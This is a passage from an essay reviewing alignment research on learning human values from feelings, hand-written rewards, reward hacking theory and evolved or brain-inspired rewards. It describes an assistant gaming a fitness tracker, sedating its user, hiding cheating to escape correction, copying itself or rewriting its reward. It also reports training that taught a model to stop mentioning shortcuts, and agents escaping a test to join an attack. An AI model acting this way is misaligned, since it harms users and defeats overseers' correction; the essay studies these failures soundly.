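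Byrnes would find out someone's values by asking them and writing down the answer, though he accepts that the answer may have little effect on how the person behaves. He also sees no obvious reason why long reflection should lead a person to one fixed set of values, or lead different people to the same set, since the strength of inborn drives varies from person to person. Feelings could therefore explain everything a person does without showing which of their desires an AI should serve.

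### Measuring feelings for training

The simplest way to measure feelings is to ask people how they feel at random moments during the day, which psychologists call experience sampling. This avoids some errors of memory, but it interrupts people and relies on their ability to describe how they feel.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used people's facial reactions as feedback. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings. They knew the researchers were recording their reactions, but nobody asked them to teach the taxi. The researchers then trained a neural network to estimate from the viewers' faces and head movements which of the three events had happened.

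Viewers' faces gave only a faint signal of reward. When six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three events by reward, five did better than chance, but only one by a statistically significant margin. The network also beat chance on recordings not used to train it. In live sessions with ten new viewers, the taxi adjusted its driving in response to their facial reactions, and in nine sessions it did better than a taxi moving at random. Seven sessions ended with the network favouring a set of rewards that leads to the best driving. The researchers then adapted the network to rank eight runs of a robot sorting rubbish, using the reactions of people from the original group. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct one, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

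The pay was essential to this design. Because the viewers earned more when the taxi did well, the researchers knew what the viewers wanted and could check their expressions against it. Nobody can pay Maya in proportion to how well her life is going, so her assistant couldn't check her expressions this way. The viewers also had nothing else to look at, whereas a frown at home may be about an email. Cui and colleagues note that even a smile can mean frustration.

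Brain recordings may be less ambiguous. When people see a mistake, their brains involuntarily produce a characteristic response, called an error-related potential, that electrodes on the scalp can detect. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used recordings from 12 people to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. For most participants, a program could tell error responses from other brain activity 70% to 90% of the time.

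| Reward used in training | Success rate late in training |
|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0% |
| The same, plus brain signals | 39% |
| The same, plus a detailed hand-written reward | 54% |

The 12 people had watched a different robot in an earlier study. Kim and colleagues replayed recordings of their reactions, so nobody reacted to the simulated arm itself. The experiment shows that such a noisy signal can be enough to train a robot, but not that a live viewer's reactions would have trained this arm.

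It is also unclear how much weight such signals should have. Kim and colleagues got their best results with the largest weight they tried, 0.7. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), success rose from 22% without brain signals to 37% at a weight of 0.3, then fell to 14% at 0.5. Results varied widely at every setting, so the best weight may differ from what these figures suggest.

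In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) used a headband to record blood flow at the front of the brain while 25 people watched or steered a robot arm and the characters in two simple games. They trained classifiers to predict from these recordings how well the robot or character was performing. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of cases a classifier catches with how often it is right when it reports one. The average F1 was 67% for telling good performance from poor, and 46% when the classifiers also had to pick out the worst. Adding a little data from a new person raised these scores for that person by 17% and 41%. The researchers did not train an agent on these signals. They defined good performance by comparing the agent's moves with those of near-optimal players, so the classifiers learned how well the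 agent was performing, which may differ from how the viewer felt.

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to predict from the view of the road whether a driver's brain would respond strongly. The training data came from 20 people driving in a virtual-reality simulator while the car in front braked without warning. Electrodes, which few people would wear all day, were needed only to collect this data. With the network's predictions as a penalty during training, a self-driving system became better at avoiding collisions, though its reward also included hand-written terms for crashes, idling and the distance to the car in front. The brain response is mainly a sign of surprise, and surprises on the road are usually bad, but an assistant that used the same penalty at home would also steer Maya away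 from pleasant surprises.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) applied a similar idea to chatbots. The researchers recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and tracked their gaze by webcam as they read answers to 1,336 questions. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. When the researchers used the reward model to train eight language models, the signals also nearly tripled the relative improvement in the models' answers. But gaze and mouse movements show attention more directly than feeling, and people may linger over a paragraph because it is good or because it is confusing.

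### Feelings as a sense of direction

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, argue that an aligned AI must model people's feelings and the underlying bodily states. People's behaviour depends on their beliefs as well as their values, so an AI can't infer their values from behaviour alone. A racing heart may feel like attraction or exertion, depending on what the person thinks caused it. Sennesh and Ramstead also consider self-report a poor measure of preference. They hope that knowing how the brain produces feelings will help an AI choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour.

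They suggest that feelings evolved from taxis, the way simple animals move towards food and away from harm. Later animals used the same machinery to steer through states of their own bodies. As a starting point, Sennesh and Ramstead model the worm *C. elegans*, which does not learn to connect events across time, so its movements reflect what it senses now and not what it expects. Their proposed signal is

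r(t) = d/dt log γ(t)

where γ is the concentration of something attractive at the worm's position. The logarithm makes the signal depend on relative change. A worm that moves from a concentration of 1 to 2 gets a total signal of log 2, or about 0.69, and so does one that moves from 10 to 20. A worm that stays at 20 gets no signal.

If human feelings work this way, feeling good means that things are getting better, not that they are good. Someone recovering from flu may feel better than a healthy person on an ordinary day. An AI that treated feelings as scores for people's situations would then wrongly rank the recovering person's situation above the healthy person's. The hypothesis is far from established, since the paper offers a plan for simulations but no experiments on people or AI systems. Sennesh and Ramstead acknowledge that a model of human feelings would also need learning across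 time and an understanding of other minds.

### Modelling a feeling without being moved by it

Soares's warning that a clever system may understand what people want and still not act on it applies to feelings too. Byrnes's introduction to the *Valence series* describes something similar within a single person. People who imagine being furious may notice only a slight rise in their heart rate. The imagined anger is part of the thought, while the real feeling is much milder. Swindlers also need to understand their victims' feelings, but they use that understanding to cheat them. Similarly, a machine could represent Maya's misery accurately and have no inclination to do anything about it.

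Sotala and Worley can reply that they never expected the model to provide the motive. Sotala's AI acts on a ranking that it draws from the map, and Worley defines alignment in terms of the AI's utility function, not its knowledge. This is a fair answer, but it leaves a large part of the problem unsolved. Designers could use a theory of feelings to decide what the machine's goal should refer to, but they would still have to find a training method that reliably gave the machine the goal of acting on the map.

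*Emotions = Reward Functions* proposes writing human affects as reward functions that drive an agent directly. These affects include surprise and the reaction to someone who breaks a norm of reciprocity. This would give the agent motives of its own, but an agent that resented unreturned favours would be more like a person without necessarily being kinder to people.

### What feelings would add in Maya's case

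Suppose the assistant asks Maya how she feels at several points in the day. It finds that the videos give her little pleasure, that she likes the idea of time to herself, and that she hates thinking of herself as someone who can't put her phone down. Sotala's method would rank the videos low despite the thirty nights, because it gives more weight to liking than to wanting. The assistant could then predict how she would feel about something she has never tried, such as spending an hour alone at nine in the evening with her phone in another room. It would also consider how she would feel about its own plans. If being controlled makes her angry, it should not lock the phone, even if she would sleep better.

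Wentworth and Lorell's approach would make the assistant more careful about what it infers from her regret. After five hours' sleep, people may feel bad about many things at seven in the morning. Suppose that on Saturdays she scrolls just as late but sleeps in until nine. If she has no regrets on Saturdays, the lost sleep probably bothers her on other days, and she may not object to the videos. If she still regrets the evening, her regret is better evidence that scrolling late goes against her values.

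Sensors could easily mislead an AI learning a person's values from her feelings. If she were staring at videos at midnight, a system that treated attention as preference would soon recommend more of them. A camera pointed at her face might detect no expression, and she would have good reason to refuse a camera in her bedroom.

She may be picking up the phone to escape a worry. If so, she may feel almost nothing about the videos themselves, and the important change is that the worry fades when she starts to scroll. To notice this, the assistant would have to ask how she felt just before she reached for the phone, as well as how she felt about the videos.

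## Writing the reward by hand from measurable signals

Some researchers would build an AI's reward from direct measurements, such as the hours of sleep recorded by a sensor in Maya's bed. Nobody has to interpret her face or ask her to compare two evenings. The researchers want to avoid relying on human judges, who may not recognise a good idea when they see it.

The best-known recent proposal comes from David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object that in RLHF people judge an answer before anyone knows what it leads to. An expert may reject an unfamiliar cake recipe that would have turned out well, and an agent trained to please that expert will never discover it. They propose rewarding the agent for results instead, and call such rewards grounded. People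 can still provide a grounded reward by reporting a result, for example by eating the cake and saying it was tasty.

The preprint lists many possible signals, including health metrics, exam results, profit, "likes", and pleasure and pain. No single signal would be enough for a general assistant, so a neural network would combine them according to what the user asks for. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might be their exam results.

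Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then adjust the network. The agent would learn to maximise the current reward, while the network would learn to change that reward so that the user becomes more satisfied. Designers would choose the signals and how users give feedback, but they wouldn't have to set the weights themselves. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback could steer a lot of learning this way.

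They see this as a safety advantage. If a company rewarded an agent for making paperclips, people would show concern long before it had used up the Earth's resources, and the reward could change in response. Silver made the same argument on a DeepMind podcast, which Byrnes (2025) quotes in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He said a system that understood people's signals of distress and happiness would change course as soon as its paperclips began to upset them. He added that getting this right would need an enormous amount of research.

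### A reward for Maya's fitness

Suppose Maya asks her assistant to improve her fitness, and the assistant's reward for each day is

reward = steps / 1,000 + hours slept

A tracker on Maya's wrist counts her steps, and a sensor in her bed measures her sleep. If she walks 9,000 steps and sleeps 7 hours, the day scores 9 + 7 = 16. But the formula uses the tracker's reading, which can change without Maya walking. Byrnes suggests that an agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker then shows 30,000 steps, the day scores 30 + 7 = 37, even though Maya is no fitter.

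Silver would remedy this by counting Maya's distress. Suppose the designers subtract 30 on any day when she shows she is upset. If the assistant grabs her tracker and she complains, the day scores only 37 − 30 = 7. The honest day now scores higher, so the remedy works against this trick, but the assistant still has other options.

| What the assistant does | Steps shown | Hours slept | Penalty | Reward |
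|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages Maya to walk | 9,000 | 7 | 0 | 16 |
| Takes her tracker and shakes it | 30,000 | 7 | 30 | 7 |
| Shakes it while she is asleep | 30,000 | 7 | 0 | 37 |
| Shakes it and sedates her for 16 hours | 30,000 | 16 | 0 | 46 |

Raising the penalty from 30 to 300 would change only the second row, and would give the agent ten times as much reason to keep Maya from noticing or complaining.

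Byrnes finds a way to game every signal in the proposal. An agent rewarded for the user's heart rate, sleep and steps could force the user to exercise forever. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe whoever runs the exam. If it had five years to raise the results, it could also make copies of itself to earn or steal money that might help. When the reward includes feedback, the agent can gain by forcing people to give good feedback. Any assistant able to do these things would know that nobody wanted them, which is why the examples sound absurd. But as with Soares's cancer-curing machine, that knowledge won't change what it does unless the reward depends on it.

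### Choosing among flawed rewards

The adjustable network is supposed to catch such failures. The preprint's sketch is too vague for Byrnes to be sure, but he pictures a small learning system, inside the reward function, that sets the weights on perhaps a hundred signals. He calls the space of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit" and objects that if every available combination of signals leads to dangerous behaviour, it doesn't matter how cleverly the system chooses among them.

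Maya's two signals are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose she tells the assistant that she is dissatisfied, and the network cuts the weight on steps to a tenth. A day with an accurate step count now scores 0.9 + 7 = 7.9, and a day with a shaken tracker scores 3 + 7 = 10. Shaking the tracker would score higher at any positive weight. If the network drops steps altogether, the assistant gains nothing by shaking the tracker, but sedating Maya for 16 hours still scores higher than letting her sleep for 7.

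Silver and Sutton could reply that their network takes in all interactions between the agent, the user and the world, so it could learn to give no credit for shaking a tracker. That improves on a weighted sum, but Byrnes answers that the agent can still game a reward function that contains a learning system, by looking for situations that the network misjudges. The safety of the design would then depend on a learned reward, which is what the proposal set out to improve on.

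### Repairing the reward after a failure

Developers already fix bad rewards by trial and error. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game went in circles collecting bonus points and ignored the race. A designer who sees this can add rewards for passing points along the course, or remove the bonuses, and train again. Byrnes thinks this method is good for today's systems and will stay profitable for years. He argues that it stops working when an agent plans well enough to foresee the repair and work around it as it would any other obstacle.

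The comparison changes when the assistant adds up its reward over a month. Thirty honest days bring 30 × 16 = 480. If the assistant shakes the tracker openly and the developers switch it off after the first day, it gets 37. If it shakes the tracker for thirty nights and nobody finds out, it gets 30 × 37 = 1,110. A simple agent will shake the tracker openly, and the developers will correct it. An agent that can foresee the correction gets more expected reward by hiding the shaking, provided its chance of escaping notice is high enough. If the only alternatives are discovery on the first day and no discovery at all, that chance must be above about 41%.

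Unlike the robot in *The Off-Switch Game*, Maya's assistant is certain of its goal, so her ability to switch it off is only a threat to its score. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that the user's feedback could be the agent's overall goal, with the other signals as means to it. But an agent that aims at high ratings, rather than treating them as evidence about its goal, has no reason to care whether they are sincere.

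Even a perfect reward function would not solve the problem of the robot that followed its bell, because an agent chooses plans using its value function, which only estimates future reward. The reward usually corrects a wrong estimate after the agent acts, but the correction may come too late if the agent's plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward function. Byrnes points out that people already change their own rewards to fit what they want. For example, some alcoholics who want to stop drinking take disulfiram, a drug that makes alcohol unpleasant. This is admirable in a person, but designers who rely on the reward to control an agent need to prevent the agent from changing it.

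Byrnes considers several ways out:

- The designers could add a rule against each failure, but the agent would look for the next loophole.
- They could reward only short-term results, such as Maya's fitness over the next hour. Researchers at DeepMind have studied a method of this kind, called MONA. It gives the agent less reason to scheme, but it also gives up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.
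- They could stop the agent from acting on bad motives. That would set the developers against a system that keeps getting better at evading them.

Byrnes still thinks that a good reward function probably exists, and that humans' inborn social drives are the best clue to it. He expects that without such a function, future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement will be indifferent to whether people live or die. He doesn't extend this prediction to today's chatbots, which get most of their behaviour from human writing, and he takes their apparent kindness as some evidence that they really are kind.

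An agent could also follow its reward exactly as written and still come into conflict with people. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has proposed a hard-wired module that would give a robot the equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity, along with a liking for human company and praise. Byrnes's earlier reply, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), points out that a robot with a hunger for battery charge would have reason to secure its own power supply in case people decided not to recharge it.

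### Sutton's answer

Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting autonomously for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene. They write that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and compare adjusting an agent's reward to how people change the goals they set each other when they see someone exploiting a loophole. They see the time it takes to learn from the physical world as a further safeguard. A new drug needs trials, however clever its designer is. This should slow an agent that works on drugs, but would do little to slow one that works entirely on computers.

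In a talk quoted by Byrnes, Sutton also responded to the general worry about hostile machines, noting that these AIs don't exist yet and asking whether the threat comes from the machines or is something people project onto them because the machines are unfamiliar. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports a similar speech, in which Sutton hoped for "decentralized cooperation" between people or machines that pursue different goals to their mutual benefit.

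Byrnes replies that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* itself reasons in detail about machines that don't exist yet, and that one can reason about their motives in the same way. He also doubts that mutual benefit is enough to ensure cooperation. Europeans in the Americas could have gained by trading peacefully with the people who lived there, but many gained more by killing or enslaving those people and taking their land. The comparison shows that the benefits of cooperation won't protect the weaker side if the stronger side can get more by force, though it doesn't show that machines would treat people as those Europeans did. Sutton's suspicion of prejudice also doesn't address the main argument, which is about what would maximise the proposed reward.

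### When a proxy reward is safe

The examples so far depend on particular formulas, and a designer might hope to find a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible at all. They compare a true reward, which captures everything that matters, with a proxy, the reward the agent actually gets. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, and J is the total reward a policy can expect. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

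J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

In other words, switching from π′ to π would look like an improvement and make things worse.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because among the eight possible combinations of clean rooms, it never ranks a worse one above a better one.

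That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. For example, suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another cleans the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time. The first policy scores 1 on the proxy and the second scores 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

The general theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all of them reachable, and finitely many actions, at least two. The reward depends only on the current state and action, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy along with every policy close enough to it. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy in it the same score, then they rank all its policies identically. A proxy that ranks the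 policies differently from the true reward is therefore hackable, unless one of the two gives every policy the same score.

The reason is that total reward is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy does so, with later occasions counting for less. Small changes to a policy can move these frequencies slightly in any direction the environment allows. Unless both rewards increase in exactly the same directions, some change raises one and lowers the other, and if the change is small enough, the new policy stays within the open set. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still contain open sets.

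For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always a proxy that is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their statement, that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on a single line. The result is encouraging for a designer who can limit what an agent may do, but the proof's method for finding such a proxy requires the true reward, which the designer doesn't have. Some infinite sets that contain no open set also allow such a proxy and others don't, and nobody has fully worked out which ones do.

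The definition is so strict that it would count a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable because the robot could neglect the dishes and solve climate change instead, even though training it to wash dishes is unlikely to lead to that. A hackable reward may also never lead to hacking if training doesn't reach the bad policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* recommends limiting the set of policies or how hard the agent optimises, and checking a trained policy before deploying it.

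*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a more modest guarantee, which covers only the policy trained on the repaired reward and a reference policy. Under the paper's assumptions, the repaired reward is not hackable on this pair, meaning that if the trained policy scores higher than the reference on the repaired reward, it is at least as good under the true reward.

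Silver and Sutton would have a health assistant use a model of the world to predict how joining a gym would affect someone's heart rate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that errors in such a model can make a worse plan look better, even when the reward is correct. This is almost unavoidable on large sets of policies, and restricting the agent to a finite set doesn't guarantee that it can be avoided.

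### Cheating in current systems

Experiments with hand-written proxies fit the theory, though hacking does not always occur. Skalse and colleagues describe work by Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings and found hacking in five. In some systems, the true reward rises with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapses, so early success is poor evidence that a proxy is safe.

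*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives a simple example of a sensible rule turning into a bad one. A reward function can punish only the lies it detects, so a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying.

Google described something close to this in October 2026. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start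 there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This makes it fairly clear that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, which removed one of the easiest ways to catch them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Training favoured reasoning without the penalised words, so the result doesn't show that the model intended to hide anything.

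Byrnes expects developers to keep fixing visible cheating, but he worries about agents capable enough to plan around the fixes. His argument therefore doesn't require today's models to cheat often.

### Where written rewards work well

Hand-written rewards have produced some of the greatest successes in AI. A program that learns chess or Go can get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, because the rules make the winner clear. AlphaZero learned this way and became far better than any human player. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof as evidence for their whole approach.

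A proof checker accepts an argument only if every step follows, so an agent can't earn the reward with a proof that merely looks convincing. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what it should, but after that the measurement and the goal are the same thing, unlike a tracker's step count and fitness.

In the discussion under Byrnes's reply, one commenter argued that reward hacking would also limit the agents' abilities, because a system that wrote impressive papers with false results would be useless, so companies would have to solve the problem before their agents became dangerous. Byrnes answered that companies could get by with a reward button that people press only once they are sure of a result. For example, an agent told to earn a billion dollars would get its reward once the money was in the bank and had passed an audit. He thinks this would work until the agent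 could seize the button.

Byrnes thinks this approach would not work for research on AI safety, because people in the field have long disagreed about which arguments are sound, and an agent could earn the reward with a persuasive mistake. The commenter thought that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. This is probably true of bridges and software, where failures eventually show. It is less clearly true of judging what is good for Maya, because she could be satisfied for years with an assistant that was bad for her.

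A hand-written reward could still be useful to Maya if the assistant had very few options. Suppose it can only dim the lights at ten, dim them at eleven, or suggest an hour alone at nine, and its reward is the number of hours she sleeps. Maya can compare all three pairs of options and check whether the reward ranks each pair as she would. She may find that dimming the lights at ten gives her the most sleep but takes away the only time she has to herself, and ask for a different reward. If the assistant could also send messages, order medicines and control every device in the house, neither she nor its designers could check all the pairs.

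## Evolving a reward, or copying the one evolution gave us

A designer who can't write a safe reward by hand could let a computer search for one. Natural selection did something similar when it gave people inborn rewards, such as the taste of food and the pleasure of company, and people who learn from these rewards often come to care about each other. Some researchers want to repeat that search on a computer, while others want to find out how the human rewards work and build a version of them into an AI.

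### The best reward for a learner

Singh and colleagues, whose simulated creature did best when its reward took account of thirst, gave the search a precise goal. The designer chooses a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions and a range of environments in which the agent might live. The designer also writes a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole life history h. The optimal reward function is then

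r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

The best reward function is the candidate whose learners achieve the highest expected fitness across the range of environments. The agent learns only from r and has no access to F.

Suppose two environments are equally likely. Agents with one reward reach a fitness of 10 in the first environment and 2 in the second, and agents with another reward reach 7 in both. The first reward averages 6 and the second averages 7, so the second is better, even though the fittest agent has the first reward. A good reward therefore captures what is true in most of the environments, such as the fact that drinking helps, and the agent's value function captures what the agent has to discover for itself, such as where the water is.

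A second experiment by the same researchers produced something like play. A creature lived in a small grid with boxes in two of the corners. When it opened a closed box, the box stood half-open for one step, and the creature could eat any food inside only during that step. The food then escaped, and the box stayed open, with a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness counted only meals. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the creature's life and held food for the next 10,000.

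The researchers searched through more than 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version gave a reward of 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, depending on how many boxes were open. A hungry creature received −0.05 per step, but only −0.01 when a box was half-open. That small difference is enough to teach a creature to open boxes. In the experiment, future rewards shrank by 1% per step, so a hungry creature that never touches a box can expect a total of −0.05 / 0.01 = −5, while one that opens a box every ten steps can expect about −4.6.

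Creatures with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and when the food arrived they began eating at close to their full rate. Creatures rewarded only for eating had to start learning about boxes at that point. Opening a box can't have been a secondary reward in that first half, because no food had ever followed it. Singh and colleagues think that curiosity and play are likewise primary rewards in animals, because they helped the animals' ancestors, whether or not they have benefited the individual animal.

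An older simulation had no explicit fitness function. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman put simulated creatures in a grid world with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. One rated the creature's current situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions, and the creature adjusted it whenever the first network's rating went up or down. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced, with mutations, and those that starved or met a predator died.

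Populations that could both learn and evolve tended to last longest, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. But in a population that survived for a very long time, some inherited behaviour became so reliable that the ratings behind it no longer affected survival. Selection then stopped keeping this part of the reward accurate, and mutations could spoil it. For example, creatures that always run from predators by instinct can evolve to rate predators as good without becoming less likely to survive.

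### Automated reward search

*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) evolved reward functions written as small computer programs. Agents learned better from some of them than from the obvious reward for the task. Language models have since made the search much more efficient, because they can propose sensible programs instead of random changes.

*Eureka* (Ma and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. It trained a robot on each one, gave GPT-4 the results and asked for better versions. The rewards it found beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks. *REvolve* (Hazra and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to driving and other tasks where good behaviour is hard to put into a formula. People watched videos of the trained agents and chose the better ones, and the system evolved new reward functions from those used to train the chosen agents.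 In another 2025 project, researchers at Google DeepMind used an automated search to find a learning rule rather than a reward function, and the rule it found beat hand-designed ones on Atari games.

All of these searches needed a measure of success. Eureka used a score for each task, DeepMind used the points in the games, and REvolve used human judges. The search can replace the designer's guesses about which reward will lead to good behaviour, but someone still has to define good behaviour.

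Suppose the designers of Maya's assistant search for a reward function, and measure fitness by the rating she gives the assistant after a year. That rating would come much too late to serve as the reward for the assistant's daily learning, but it can still guide the choice between reward functions. But using it as the fitness measure leaves the same loophole as using it as the reward, because the search will also favour any reward function that produces assistants which flatter Maya or learn to enter the ratings themselves.

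They also can't assume that the winning assistant cares about what they measured. The creature in the grid wanted to open boxes, and would have kept opening them even if the food had never come. Ackley and Littman's approach doesn't require anyone to write a fitness measure, but it selects for whatever survives in the simulated world, so there is no particular reason to expect the survivors to care about people.

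### How genes could reward a thought

Copying the human reward would avoid a new search, since evolution has already carried one out. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues for learning from the brain in The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026). In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorized harm, then went back to work when another agent urged it on. Zador concludes that the agents knew the attack was wrong but didn't care. He counts a system as knowing that something is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and as caring if the fact changes what it does. In animals, a small set of wants such as hunger keeps control over a much larger brain, and Zador thinks AI needs something similar.

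Hunger is fairly easy to build in because the body can measure its own energy, but social wants are harder. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, raised the problem in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He could see how evolution might make people like a smell, since a smell is a chemical. But people also want others to think well of them, and he asked how genes could attach a reward to something the brain has to do a great deal of work to detect. He considered whether genes might refer to a fixed place in the brain that always does this work. He rejected the idea because when surgeons remove half of a child's brain, the functions of the missing half can move to the other side.

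In the same interview, he suggested that emotions act as a value function that evolution partly built in. His example was a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

The example is weaker than it sounds. It closely resembles the case of Elliot in Antonio Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994), whose frontal lobes were damaged by a tumour and the operation to remove it. Much of what that part of the brain does depends on learning, so Elliot may have lost evaluations he had learned, which would tell us little about what evolution built in. The region also helps with planning, so his flat feelings and bad decisions could be separate effects of the injury, without one causing the other.

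Byrnes has spent years on the puzzle that Sutskever left open. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex. Its output is useless at first, but it gradually builds a model of the world. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It contains inborn rules, such as that cold should cause goosebumps, and sends the rewards that the Learning Subsystem learns from. The cortex may use similar learning methods in squirrels and people, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts.

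Concepts such as debt or popularity are in the cortex, not the Steering Subsystem. Because each cortex learns from scratch, no gene can specify which of its cells will end up representing a friend. The Steering Subsystem therefore has its own circuits for processing sensory input. For example, mice have an inborn circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey, and makes them run. People seem to have comparable detectors for faces and voices.

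An inborn face detector can't respond to a friend in another city. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses a simpler case to explain how the reward gets from seeing a face to thinking about the person. Suppose someone sees a large spider and shuts their eyes. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, they would feel better at once, and would soon learn not to worry about a spider behind them. This doesn't happen, so the brain must also be able to punish the thought of a spider.

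He proposes that the brain does this with a learned predictor, which uses activity in the cortex to predict whether an inborn detector is about to respond. Thinking about an absent friend activates many of the same concepts as seeing the friend, so the predictor responds to both. The Steering Subsystem turns the predictor's output into a real reward or punishment, without needing a concept of a friend. People can therefore feel a rush of pleasure when they realise that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, although nothing around them has changed.

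### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes thinks that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces several social rewards. The reward depends on whether your brain has classed the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person seems to be thinking about you.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
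| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

The left-hand column can be put roughly as a formula:

reward = s × a × v

Here v is how well the other person seems to feel, a is how important they seem, and s is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. Byrnes describes these influences in words, and the numbers are only for illustration. If a close friend is in pain, with v = −4 and a = 1, the reward is −4. The same pain in a stranger who seems unimportant, with a = 0.1, gives a reward of −0.4. In an enemy with a = 1, it gives a reward of +4.

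An AI with only Sympathy Reward would be dangerous, because it would want only to raise v and might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. If Maya's assistant had this drive, it might consider slipping an antidepressant into her tea. Byrnes thinks people mostly refrain from such things because of Approval Reward. They enjoy the approval of people they admire, and they get a fainter pleasure from imagining that approval, perhaps thousands of times a day. He thinks pride is this fainter pleasure. So someone who admires honest people comes to enjoy being honest, even when nobody is watching.

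In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he contrasts this with "behaviorist" rewards, which depend only on outward actions and the state of the world. The rewards suggested for Maya's fitness were all behaviorist, so they couldn't penalise the assistant for shaking her tracker in secret. A reward that depends on thoughts could penalise the plan itself, as soon as the assistant thought about how Maya would feel if she knew.

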